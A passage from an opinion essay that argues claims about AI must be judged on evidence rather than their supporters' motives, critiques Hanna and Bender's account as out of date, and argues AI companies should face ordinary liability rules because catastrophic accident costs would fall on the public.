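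A motive for believing something doesn't make it false. Drug companies profit from saying that their vaccines work, and many vaccines do work. A claim about how fast software can improve is likewise true or false whatever its first supporters thought about eugenics. Good had no company to promote when he described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Critics can have motives too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, and the Center for AI Safety needs donors who worry about AI.

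A motive makes a person's word weaker evidence, so people have to look at what AI has done. Hanna and Bender's account of that is out of date. In June 2025, they described chatbots as programs that are good at predicting words. Since then, a computer has checked several major mathematical proofs found by systems of that general kind.

Their point about accountability has held up better because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. If the companies are right that they may soon build something they can't control, a promise of future abundance is an even worse reason to excuse them from the rules that other industries follow. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If that is true, most of the loss would fall on the public, which holds no shares and had no vote on whether to take the risk.
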